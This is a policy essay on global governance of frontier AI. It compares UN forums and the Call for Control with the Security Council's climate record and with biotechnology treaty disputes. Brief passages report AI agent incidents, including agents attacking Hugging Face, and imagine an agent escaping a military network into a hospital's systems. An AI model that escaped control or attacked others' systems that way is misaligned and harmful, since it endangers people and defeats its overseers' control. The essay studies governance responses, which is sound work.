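Twenty-two leaders signed the appeal at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the appeal remained open to others. Eleven of the first 20 countries were European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

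None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed at the launch. This was predictable for the United States, China and Russia, but less so for France and Britain, which both called for regulation in the Council two days later. India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria and Pakistan did not sign either. The Call therefore has the support of many middle-sized states, some of them rich, but not of the two governments that would have to enforce most of its demands.

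Only five of the first 20 countries (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) belong to the G77. This lends some support to doubts that developing countries will give priority to catastrophic risk. But the Call was new, and its sponsors had accommodated the development agenda by asking governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access. Kenya and South Africa, at least, saw the two aims as compatible.

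### What 128 speeches can tell us

The Assembly president counted 128 speeches, out of 194, that raised AI. This count measures attention, though news reports often treat it as a sign of alarm. A speaker who wanted cheaper chips counts the same as one who feared a rogue model. The number is also uncertain, since UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gave 135 leaders for the same high-level week, up from three in 2017.

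Jahangir and Hendrix collected statements from governments outside the West and China, ten of them from the general debate. Besides the appeals for access and representation, the statements include South Korea's proposal for a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which AI would improve health care, social security and housing, and Japan's promotion of the Hiroshima process. In the selected passages, none of the ten speakers warned of losing control of AI or of terrorists using it to make weapons, though Nigeria's came closest by mentioning war in passing.

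Ten excerpts are a small sample, and journalists choose striking ones. A speech about access is poor evidence that a government ignores other risks. South Africa's foreign minister talked about minerals and an African role in rule-making three days after his president signed the Call. Türkiye's foreign minister signed it too, a day before President Erdoğan told the Assembly that a common legal framework was overdue. To find out how many governments worry about catastrophe, someone would have to read all 128 speeches and sort them by the danger each describes.

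### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados had argued at the Assembly that every state should help write the rules. In November it co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN in Bridgetown, the strongest evidence so far that one agenda can cover both access and catastrophic risk. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres urged governments to develop within a year the risk framework he had proposed in September, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control.

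Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units to give countries a basic level of computing power. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, a familiar development demand despite the document's safety title. Xinhua's account does not mention any agreed test, threshold or duty on developers, so critics could fairly see Bridgetown as a less overt case of development concerns crowding out catastrophic risk.

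Both readings are partly right. A small island state put human control of frontier models on a UN summit's agenda, which the major powers had not done in Geneva. But the most specific proposals concerned equipment, perhaps because participants could offer that themselves but could not make an American or Chinese company submit to a test. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will decide how hard to push for the framework.

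### Dual-use models and the non-military limit

Resolution 79/325 keeps the Panel and the Dialogue out of military matters. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres told the Geneva meeting that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, but that "AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield.

Suppose an army rents a commercial model to manage its supplies, and an agent running on it escapes the army's network and gets into a hospital's computers. The Panel could study the harm to the hospital, but its experts would have to examine a military system to explain it. The First Committee could discuss the military system, but it has no scientific panel of its own on AI. Each forum would have part of the evidence, and no one would be responsible for combining it.

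Secrecy makes this worse. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a classified process for identifying the most sensitive frontier models and a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to models before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. Some of the best information about dangerous civilian models may therefore end up with security officials, and the Panel cannot demand it.

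The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, told the Dialogue's organizers that NATO, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the First Committee were holding parallel conversations with no connection to the Dialogue. It proposed a reporting line from the Dialogue to the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs. This would take few resources, and officials on each side could at least learn about incidents that crossed from one forum's remit into another's, but it would not settle which forum should act.

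Removing the limit would probably be a mistake for now. Negotiators tightened the wording in draft after draft, which suggests that some governments would not have accepted the new bodies without the limit. A Dialogue with military AI on its agenda might also spend its two days repeating the dispute over autonomous weapons. The Assembly would do better to state that misuse by criminals and terrorists, and accidents with civilian models, remain within the remit even if they affect national security.

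### One institution or several?

If the problem is that one forum handles too much, a separate body for catastrophic risk might help. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to examine the wider question of whether to centralise AI governance. They found that a central institution would have more political power and be more efficient, for example because small countries would have fewer meetings to attend. But they warned that it could be too slow and brittle to keep up with the technology, and that it would be difficult to attract many members while imposing strict rules.

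They thought other effects depended on how the institutions were designed. A well-designed central body could discourage forum shopping and coordinate policy, but forum shopping is sometimes useful, and separate institutions can learn to divide the work. They concluded that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last for now, and wanted researchers to watch whether it was becoming organized on its own or was inadequate.

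The claim that development crowds out catastrophic risk is one case of a general trade-off between membership and strictness. If one universal body handles both access to AI and frontier safety, the members who care about access can outnumber or outlast the rest. A body with fewer members could set stricter rules, but it would have less legitimacy in the countries affected by its decisions.

Later writers have mostly preferred several institutions. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues sketched a different kind of body for each of four functions: building scientific consensus, setting and possibly monitoring safety standards, giving countries access to advanced AI, and doing safety research. Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward* (2024) that competition between states and the poor condition of existing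 institutions made an ambitious new body unrealistic, and that governments should strengthen and coordinate those institutions instead.

The UN AI Advisory Body took a middle position in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It called the need for global governance "irrefutable", because companies gather AI's raw materials worldwide and deploy its models across borders. It did not recommend an international AI agency, but said that one with powers to monitor and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. Two years later, after the agent incidents, the Call for Control took up that idea in its proposed institution.

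Others still want to address development and catastrophic risk together. The roadmap that Camelli and de Mooij proposed would put frontier-model evaluation and equitable access in one instrument. Neither subject could then be dropped while the other advanced, but governments would have to agree on both, and a dispute over money could delay the testing of dangerous models.

The record since 2020 supports having separate bodies with firm links between them. The Panel has done better on catastrophic risk than the Dialogue because its members do not have to negotiate with governments. The Call's sponsors moved faster than any universal forum could have, and some of their demands reached a wider group through Bridgetown. But this is only modest evidence that the separate bodies are starting to coordinate on their own, since the most important link, between civilian and military forums, is still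 missing.

### The May 2027 session as a test

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The new co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The session will run back-to-back with the UN's yearly forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. That will make attendance cheaper for small delegations, but it may also mean that most attendees are development officials.

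It will be a fairer test than Geneva because this time the co-chairs must also lead governments to "common understandings" on priorities. The first co-chairs reported that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) noted. The following evidence would help to settle the dispute:

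| Evidence in 2027 | Would support the crowding-out claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Safety appears only as interoperability | A separate item covers loss of control or weapons misuse |
| Common understandings | Only children, capacity and cooperation | An agreed definition of a serious incident, or a baseline for testing |
| The Panel's work on agents | The Panel presents it and governments move on | Governments respond to it in the agreed text |
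| Opposition to stronger safety wording | Mostly from states that want the time for access | Mostly from states with frontier developers |

The last row matters most because a weak text could result from either developing countries' priorities or the major powers' refusal to accept limits, and each needs a different remedy. If developing countries' focus on access crowds out risk, a separate safety body would help. If the United States, China or Russia is blocking the subject, a new body that needs their consent would face the same objection.

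Successive drafts of the common understandings would be better evidence than the final text, because they would show what governments removed and when. The UN published drafts of resolution 79/325 in 2025, and the co-chairs could do the same in 2027. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized pointed out that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, so there may not be another chance to compare drafts.

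## Can a security body take up a global risk? The climate record

Some governments want the Security Council to deal with frontier AI, while others say the subject belongs in forums where every state has a seat. Diplomats have had much the same argument about climate change since 2007. Climate change already had its own treaty by then, with nearly every state as a member and development at the centre of its work. The record since then shows what happens when governments bring the Council a global risk that another forum already covers.

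### The bargain in the climate convention

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, gives its members "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every state must help to protect the climate, but rich states must do more because they caused most of the problem and can better afford to act. Developed countries promised to cut emissions first and to give developing countries money and technology. Under Article 4, how much developing countries do depends on whether rich countries keep those promises.

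Later agreements still asked more of developed countries, but on different terms. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for developed countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every member sets its own target, and developed countries must still provide finance to developing ones. Members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a group of poor countries can hold up a text it dislikes.

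In 2009 developed countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they delivered it late. Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) noted that they reaffirmed the commitment, still unfulfilled, at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. When the Security Council voted on climate change a month later, the broken promise came up repeatedly.

### From the first debate to Lake Chad

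Britain's foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired the UN Security Council's first debate on climate change on 17 April 2007. According to the record of the *5663rd meeting* (2007), she argued that an unstable climate would worsen causes of conflict such as migration and competition for resources. She also said that Britain was not trying to pre-empt the climate convention.

Developing countries had objected the day before, in the Group of 77 and China's *Letter dated 16 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* (2007). Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, complained of the Council's "ever-increasing encroachment" on other UN bodies. He said climate change was a matter of sustainable development, which the Charter leaves to the General Assembly and ECOSOC, and he repeated the demand for finance and technology. China wanted the debate to be a one-off, with no outcome document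 or follow-up.

The bloc was less united than the letter suggested. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007) reports that Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, compared the threat climate change posed to small islands with the threat guns and bombs posed to large nations. The islands wanted the Council to keep the subject under review, but not to negotiate emissions. In 2009 they persuaded the General Assembly to adopt a resolution on climate change and security, according to Climate Diplomacy. The Assembly invited UN bodies to act "within their respective mandates", a phrase each side could interpret in its own favour.

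In July 2011, Germany sought a Security Council presidential statement on climate change. Members were still arguing over the text during the debate, and the American ambassador, Susan Rice, said that failure to agree would be "pathetic". Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told them that climate change was itself a threat to international peace and security, as reported in the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011). The fifteen members agreed only that its possible effects might, in the long run, aggravate some existing threats. They also asked the Secretary-General to include information on climate change in his reports wherever it was driving a conflict. UN officials did little about this request for years, partly because they lacked the staff, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and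 Climate Change* (2021).

Supporters got further by dealing with one conflict at a time. In March 2017 Council members toured the countries around Lake Chad, where the jihadist group Boko Haram was fighting several governments. Niger's president, Mahamadou Issoufou, told them Boko Haram would not have taken root if the lake had not shrunk. He impressed his visitors, though he was probably simplifying. The lake shrank drastically in the 1970s and 1980s, but later research found that it was no longer shrinking.

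On 31 March 2017 all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including Russia and China, voted for *Resolution 2349 (2017)* on the Lake Chad Basin, which deals mostly with terrorism, aid and displaced people. In paragraph 26 the Council recognized the "adverse effects of climate change and ecological changes among other factors" on the region's stability, and emphasized that governments and the UN needed to assess and manage the risks. Diplomats then reused the wording, with variations, for Mali, Somalia, South Sudan and other African cases, and in 2021 for Cyprus and Iraq.

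### The draft that Russia vetoed

In 2020 Germany and nine other members drafted a resolution on climate and security in general. They wanted a special representative, regular reports and climate advisers in UN missions. China and Russia disliked the draft, but the Trump administration opposed it most strongly, and Germany shelved it. The Biden administration reversed the American position, and in September 2021 Ireland and Niger circulated a new draft that drew on the German one.

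The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2021) was modest. It asked the Secretary-General to report within two years on how climate change affected security in places already on the Council's agenda, and asked for climate risk to become "a central component" of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies. Missions would consider the subject within their existing mandates and train staff within existing resources. The draft did not invoke Chapter VII or limit emissions, and it acknowledged the climate convention and the Paris Agreement as the primary forums for negotiating the global response.

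Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) describes how China, India and Russia sent the other members nearly identical letters. The three governments disputed the scientific link between climate change and security and called the Council's limited membership unfair to everyone else. Ireland and Niger dropped the proposed special representative from the draft resolution, but the three governments still would not support it.

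On 13 December 2021 twelve members voted for the draft. India and Russia voted against it and China abstained, so Russia's vote was a veto. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, about 60 of them members of the G77, which had objected as a bloc in 2007. The three governments explained their votes at the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021):

- Russia objected to a general, automatic link between climate change and security. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the link would distract members from the real causes of wars. He called it a "ticking time bomb", because someone could use it to put almost any country on the Council's agenda.
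- India said the purpose was to take decisions without most developing countries. In its view, rich countries were also trying to obscure their failure to pay, and it asked them for $1 trillion in climate finance.
- China warned against "securitization" and said it was far from clear how climate change leads to security risks. It complained that the draft left out differentiated responsibilities, and suggested that the Council monitor whether rich countries kept their promises.

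India's suspicion about motives is hard to reconcile with the fact that Niger, one of the world's poorest countries, helped write the draft. Nebenzia's claim to be defending the 80 countries that "did not support" the draft was even weaker, because those countries had only not co-sponsored it, and one of them, Kenya, had just voted in favour.

Russia's main objection was more coherent. It had accepted climate language on Lake Chad, and it joined China and India in offering a separate draft on the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. NUPI's *Russia’s ‘nyet’ does not mean climate security is off the Security Council agenda* notes that Russia had also accepted a climate change decision that December in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which decides by consensus. Russia could therefore tolerate the subject in a particular conflict, or in a body without enforcement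 powers, but not as a general part of the Council's work.

Kenya made the best criticism from among the draft's supporters. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, pointed out that some of the strongest supporters had just backed away in Glasgow from earlier climate commitments. He asked what they could promise in New York that they could not promise in Glasgow, and wanted the Council to give as much attention to the countries that caused climate change as to those that suffer from it.

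### After the veto

Conflict and climate researchers Krampe and de Coning expected the veto to delay a general resolution by "another year or two" without stopping the UN's practical work. They underestimated the delay, but the practical work did continue. *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (Kyed and Chambers, January 2026) found that climate security still had no formal mandate of its own but had become part of the work of 11 missions.

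Much of the UN's work on climate and security depends on arrangements that a veto cannot stop. In 2018 three UN bodies set up the Climate Security Mechanism, a small team that helps the rest of the UN analyse climate risks. Voluntary contributions fund it, including early money from Sweden. In 2020 ten Security Council members started an informal expert group. China and Russia objected, so the founders called it a group "of Members of the Security Council" to show that it was not an official body. Russia attended the first meeting only as an observer.

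The mechanism's annual report, CSM (2026), describes its support for UN offices in Afghanistan and Central Africa and at the African Union. The African Union's Peace and Security Council held an open session on climate change in February 2026, where the UN's envoy, Parfait Onanga-Anyanga, said that climate change was already driving instability (UNOAU, *SRSG Parfait Onanga-Anyanga addresses AUPSC*, 2026). Brown and Brubaker (2026) reported in *Climate Security* in July that Britain had announced a taskforce on climate security under its climate and defence ministries.

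The Security Council's climate work is still fragile. Kyed and Chambers describe strain from geopolitical divisions, funding cuts and the American withdrawal from climate commitments. The United States opposed a general resolution on climate in 2020, voted for one in 2021 and is now an obstacle again, so supporters could not count on passing one even if Russia dropped its opposition.

### Securitisation theory

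China's warning about "securitization" uses a term from international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker makes a "securitising move" by declaring that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or something else of great value, and claiming that the emergency justifies breaking the normal rules. If the relevant audience accepts this, the issue is securitised and leaves ordinary politics.

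The theory applies whether or not a danger is real, so an asteroid and an imaginary conspiracy could both be securitised. The scholars who developed it were wary of securitisation because emergencies tend to cut debate short and give more power to whoever promises protection. They generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics.

Ban's 2011 speech and the Pacific islands' comparison with guns and bombs fit the first half of the definition. The second half is not met, because Ireland and Niger did not ask to break any rules. They wanted a report, some training and better analysis, so climate change would not have been securitised in the theory's sense even if their draft had passed. Lucile Maertens suggested in *Climatizing the UN Security Council* (2021) that the influence also ran the other way, as climate concerns and experts entered the Council's work.

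Critics have long complained that the theory is vague about which audience has to be convinced. In the Security Council, the voting rule largely determines this. The sponsors convinced 113 governments and twelve Council members, but they also needed Russia not to use its veto.

The case also shows that opponents react to a forum's powers as much as to a draft's wording. India and Russia feared coercive measures that nobody had proposed. They had some grounds, since the Council had used Chapter VII to make general law on terrorism in 2001 and on weapons in 2004. But the Council could do the same on climate change without this draft, and Russia could veto sanctions just as it had vetoed the draft's request for a report.

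### Did the Council's attention achieve anything?

Sceptics have strong evidence, since in nineteen years the Council has not required any state to cut emissions or pay for adaptation. Security Council Report thought no one would reasonably expect the Council to lead on cutting emissions. But many speakers had called climate change one of the greatest threats to humanity, and a request for better reports is a small response to that.

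The causal link between climate change and conflict is also uncertain. Security Council Report cites interviews with 12 leading social scientists who ranked climate low among the causes of past conflicts, well behind poverty, weak states, inequality and earlier wars. A review it also cites found that 62.3 per cent of studies linked climate variables to more conflict. The two findings are compatible if climate change makes existing conflicts somewhat worse without starting many. In that case, a peacekeeping mission that put climate first could neglect more important causes, as Russia argued.

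Those who think the Council's attention changed practice point to the work of UN missions. According to Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, the UN sent a climate security adviser to its mission in Somalia to analyse risks and coordinate agencies' responses. In April 2021 the deputy head of the South Sudan mission told the informal expert group how floods and drought were increasing the risk of conflict, and how his staff tried to reduce tensions between herders and farmers. Mission mediators can, for example, negotiate a cattle route that avoids planted fields before the dry season forces the herds south.

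That is good evidence that missions now do different things, but it does not show that fewer people died. Missions that tried to calm disputes between herders and farmers may have been doing so before anyone called that work climate security. The gains also last only as long as the missions. The Council had recognized climate effects in Mali, but the peacekeepers left in 2023 because the military government wanted them out.

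The Council's practice supports the more favourable reading, though on a small scale. The Council helped UN staff deal with some consequences of climate change in countries already at war. It did nothing about the causes, and its climate work in the field grew without the general resolution on which diplomats spent so much effort.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest difference between climate and AI risks is speed. Climate damage builds up over decades, so the Council rarely has to act on a particular day. A pathogen designed with an AI model could spread in days, and the Council responds much better to emergencies like that. It held its meeting on frontier AI about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

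But the difference is smaller for prevention. A government that wanted the Council to stop a dangerous training run would have to persuade it with forecasts, as climate advocates did. China complained that nobody had shown how climate change leads to insecurity, and a member could easily object that nobody had shown how a misaligned model leads to mass harm. Members might then agree to act only after a serious incident.

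AI is also easier for the Council to address than climate change because fewer actors are involved. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars and farms in every country, so a climate resolution with real force would have to reach almost the whole world economy. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the Council could set out exactly what their governments must require of them. This advantage shrinks as open models spread. With few actors, each one also matters more. If one large emitter refuses to act, other countries' cuts still reduce warming, but one frontier developer that ignored safety rules could cause a catastrophe by itself.

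The permanent members' conflict of interest on climate also applies to AI, where it is worse. China and the United States produce about 45 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, and hold about twice that share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Security Council Report thought the permanent members would resist sanctioning themselves over emissions, but the Council never voted on such sanctions. Russia vetoed even a draft that restrained no emitter. Limits on frontier AI would directly restrain companies on which Washington and Beijing depend.

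Opponents of Council action on AI have a weaker argument about the proper forum than India had on climate. India could point to a convention with binding duties and almost thirty years of negotiation. The Global Dialogue has neither, so a Council resolution on AI would take less away from it.

The distrust over money does apply to AI. Developing countries could ask Kimani's question again if rich governments sought a security resolution on AI before paying into the UN's proposed AI fund. Paying first would not persuade a permanent member that was protecting its own companies, but that member would find it harder to claim to be defending the poor.

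Supporters of Council action could also copy the method that worked for Lake Chad by adding wording on AI to mission mandates one at a time. The informal expert group on technology, which first met in November 2026, resembles the climate group of 2020. With such wording, a peacekeeping mission in eastern Congo might track armed groups' use of drones and fabricated videos. Russia and China would probably accept some of this, as they accepted the Lake Chad wording in 2017, because it would put no duties on the companies that train frontier models.

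## What happens when forums make conflicting rules? The biotechnology record

Governments that wanted the Security Council to stay out of climate change could point to another forum that already had binding rules. For biotechnology, several forums have binding rules, because governments have written treaties since the 1970s in bodies for disarmament, trade, the environment, farming and health. Nobody has the authority to decide which treaty takes precedence when they conflict. Biotechnology is therefore a guide to what may happen if several forums also make binding rules for AI.

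### Two rules for one bag of seed

The WTO's rule comes from the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), or SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. Each government may decide how much protection it wants, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment and may not keep them "without sufficient scientific evidence". If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets the government act provisionally, as long as it seeks more information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

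The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in Montreal in January 2000, gives more weight to scientific uncertainty. It is part of the Convention on Biological Diversity and covers living modified organisms, such as genetically modified (GM) seeds. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), an exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of seed for planting. The importing government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, and a failure to reply does not count as consent. It must carry out a risk assessment, but a lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision" to avoid harm.

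Suppose an exporter offers GM maize to a country where wild relatives of maize grow, and only two small studies have looked at whether the new gene would spread to them. The government could probably refuse the maize under either agreement. Under the SPS Agreement, it would then have to seek better evidence and review its decision. Under the Protocol, the exporter could ask for a review if new evidence appeared, but the government would not have to look for any. The two rules differ mainly in how long doubt can justify a refusal and who has to resolve it.

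The negotiators foresaw the conflict and left it unresolved. One sentence of the Protocol's preamble says that it does not change countries' rights and duties under existing agreements. The next says that this is not meant to subordinate the Protocol to other agreements. The Miami Group, made up of the United States, Canada, Argentina and three other farm exporters, had pushed for the first sentence, and the EU for the second.

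The two agreements also differ in enforcement. A WTO member can take another to a panel without its consent, and can ask to retaliate with tariffs if it wins. The Protocol has a compliance committee that mostly offers advice and help. An exporter with a complaint therefore had good reason to prefer the WTO.

### The EC-Biotech case

In May 2003, three members of the Miami Group, the United States, Canada and Argentina, complained to the WTO that the European Communities, as the EU was then known there, had stopped approving GM products in October 1998. They also objected that some member states were banning products the EU had already approved, according to the US trade office's case history, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The choice of forum served their interests, but they had no real alternative. None of them had joined the Protocol, and it did not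 enter into force until September, two weeks after the WTO set up the panel.

The panel found that there was a moratorium on approvals, although no European body had announced one and the European Communities denied that it existed. According to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals through their actions or failure to act.

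In its report of 29 September 2006, the panel held that the moratorium had caused "undue delay", which the SPS Agreement forbids. It found such delay for 24 of the 27 products the complainants had listed. It also ruled against all the national bans at issue because the member states had not based them on proper risk assessments. These states could not rely on the exception for insufficient scientific evidence, since the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products.

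The WTO panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal. In *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, published by the American Society of International Law, trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho noted that the panel had taken three years and written about 1,000 pages, plus another 1,000 of annexes. He doubted that a WTO case had been a fruitful way to handle the dispute.

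The European side had asked the panel to read the SPS Agreement in the light of the Protocol. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of other rules of international law that are "applicable in the relations between the parties". The WTO panel accepted that the Protocol was a rule of international law, but thought "the parties" meant all the members of the WTO. The European argument would have failed even if the phrase meant only the four governments in the dispute, because the United States had not signed the Protocol, and Canada and Argentina had signed but not ratified it. The panel could not see why a sovereign state would let a treaty it had rejected change the meaning of one it had accepted.

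The panel said it could still consult other treaties, much as it would a dictionary, if it found them informative. But the European side had not explained how the Protocol would help interpret any particular WTO provision, so the panel did not rely on it. The panel also refused to say whether precaution had become a general principle of law that binds everyone, because judges and scholars still disagreed.

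*WTO and MEAs* (2007), a post on a trade law blog, called the ruling puzzling because the panel had affirmed that outside treaties matter in WTO cases and then left the Protocol out. The reasoning favours governments that stay outside environmental treaties, because hardly any treaty binds every member of the WTO. The panel left open what it would do if every government in a dispute had joined the outside treaty.

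The case is weaker evidence of a clash between science and precaution than people often suggest. The Protocol also gives importing governments a deadline for decisions, and the United States argued that nothing in it condones a moratorium on them. No panel has yet ruled on the harder case, in which a government that has joined the Protocol promptly refuses a product, citing scientific uncertainty.

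### Twenty years of status reports

Nobody appealed, and the European Communities promised to comply. The parties extended the deadline several times. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later the two sides agreed to suspend that request. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, in return for regular talks about market access.

The EU had begun approving products again in 2004, before the ruling. By December 2010 it had approved 34 products since the panel began work, according to the WTO (2010), although the United States complained that it had approved none since August. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half of them did so. Agri Marketing, a trade magazine, reported that American officials objected to member states opting out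 after regulators had found a product safe.

The dispute continues. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials complained of "undue delays", the panel's phrase from 2006, and noted that the Commission had authorized only two products so far that year. The EU still files status reports. According to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), it told WTO members that EU governments had voted on several more GM soybeans and maizes and reached "no opinion", meaning there was no sufficient majority for or against. In such cases, the Commission usually approves the product itself.

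The lawsuit probably helped to reopen the European market to imported GM feed, though the EU had also passed labelling and approval laws in 2003 that made approvals easier to defend at home. The case did not settle the disagreement about risk, and European governments that opposed the crops found legal grounds that the panel had not examined.

An AI dispute could start in the same way. Suppose a future treaty allowed precaution, and the EU relied on it to keep American surgical robots that run on a frontier model off its market until somebody could explain the model's mistakes. The United States could complain to the WTO. On the 2006 panel's reasoning, the treaty would not count unless the United States had ratified it. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, but that signature would not be enough to make the convention count, just as Canada's and Argentina's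 signatures on the Protocol were not.

But the EU would have a better chance of winning than it had in 2006, because the SPS Agreement does not cover surgical robots, and the WTO's agreement on technical barriers treats science as one consideration among several and does not require a formal risk assessment. The United States may not want a panel at all. It objects to how WTO judges have ruled, and on 24 November 2026 it refused for the 102nd time to let members refill the Appellate Body, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting Brazil complained of a 25 per cent duty that the United States had imposed on most Brazilian goods after its own investigation. A government that can impose such duties on a trading partner whose AI rules it dislikes has less need of any forum. Weaker exporters would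 lose the most without panels, since a panel is the only place where they face the EU on roughly equal terms.

### Who controls a seed or a virus?

Trade and environment officials disagreed about when a country could keep a GM product out. In a second biotechnology dispute, governments argued about who could take genetic material and who had to share the profits. Raustiala and Victor introduced the idea of a regime complex with this second dispute.

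In 1983 members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization agreed, in a non-binding text, that plant genetic material was the heritage of mankind and should be freely available. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 gave each state sovereign rights over the genetic resources on its territory, so companies would need that state's consent and have to share the benefits. The WTO's intellectual property agreement then required most members to grant patents on micro-organisms and some form of protection for new plant varieties. In 2001 the Food and Agriculture Organization's members adopted a seed treaty that restored easy access to 64 crops and forage plants under a standard contract.

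A breeder who wants a Peruvian potato variety can now use the standard contract, but a drug company that wants a compound from a wild Peruvian plant must get the government's permission and negotiate terms. Either may later seek a patent. Raustiala and Victor expected negotiators facing conflicting rules to write vague provisions and leave national officials to work out the contradictions when applying those provisions. The Protocol's preamble fits this description fairly well.

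The dispute reached health bodies through bird flu. Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Indonesia claimed sovereign rights under the biodiversity convention over viruses that health officials had long shared freely. In this case, the overlap between biodiversity and health rules gave a weaker state leverage. In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza, under which companies that use the samples pay an annual contribution and promise some of their vaccines or other products.

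The framework covers only influenza. Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and developing countries afterwards wanted similar terms for other diseases. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. Manufacturers that take part would give the WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), which they must adopt before the agreement can open for signature.

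Negotiators missed the first deadline for the annex, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The African countries have proposed a "federated" model and the EU a "hybrid" one. Both include a network of laboratories under WHO coordination, recognized databases of genetic sequences, and binding contracts. They differ on who should hold the material and data, on what terms others may use them, and when a company starts to owe something in return. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts that they wanted the annex to include. Other states would set only minimum requirements and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer.

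In September 2026, negotiators did not reach consensus on the laboratories, the databases or the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. They met again in November. They still aim to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026).

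James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, thinks the negotiators have chosen the wrong point of leverage. His briefing note, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), argues that a company can usually get a pathogen or its sequence from somewhere else, and that it is hard to prove which sample the company used. He would impose the duties when governments authorize and buy the products, because manufacturers cannot avoid those steps. His point about leverage is strong, but the markets that matter most to manufacturers are in rich countries, so his scheme would depend on governments that have little to gain from it. African governments insist on the link to pathogens because they have samples to offer.

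AI developers' use of data raises a similar difficulty. A country whose people speak a rare language could demand a share of the benefits from models trained on its texts, but it would struggle to prove which texts a company had used and could not recall those already public. Advanced chips are easier to trace and withhold, and few countries can make them.

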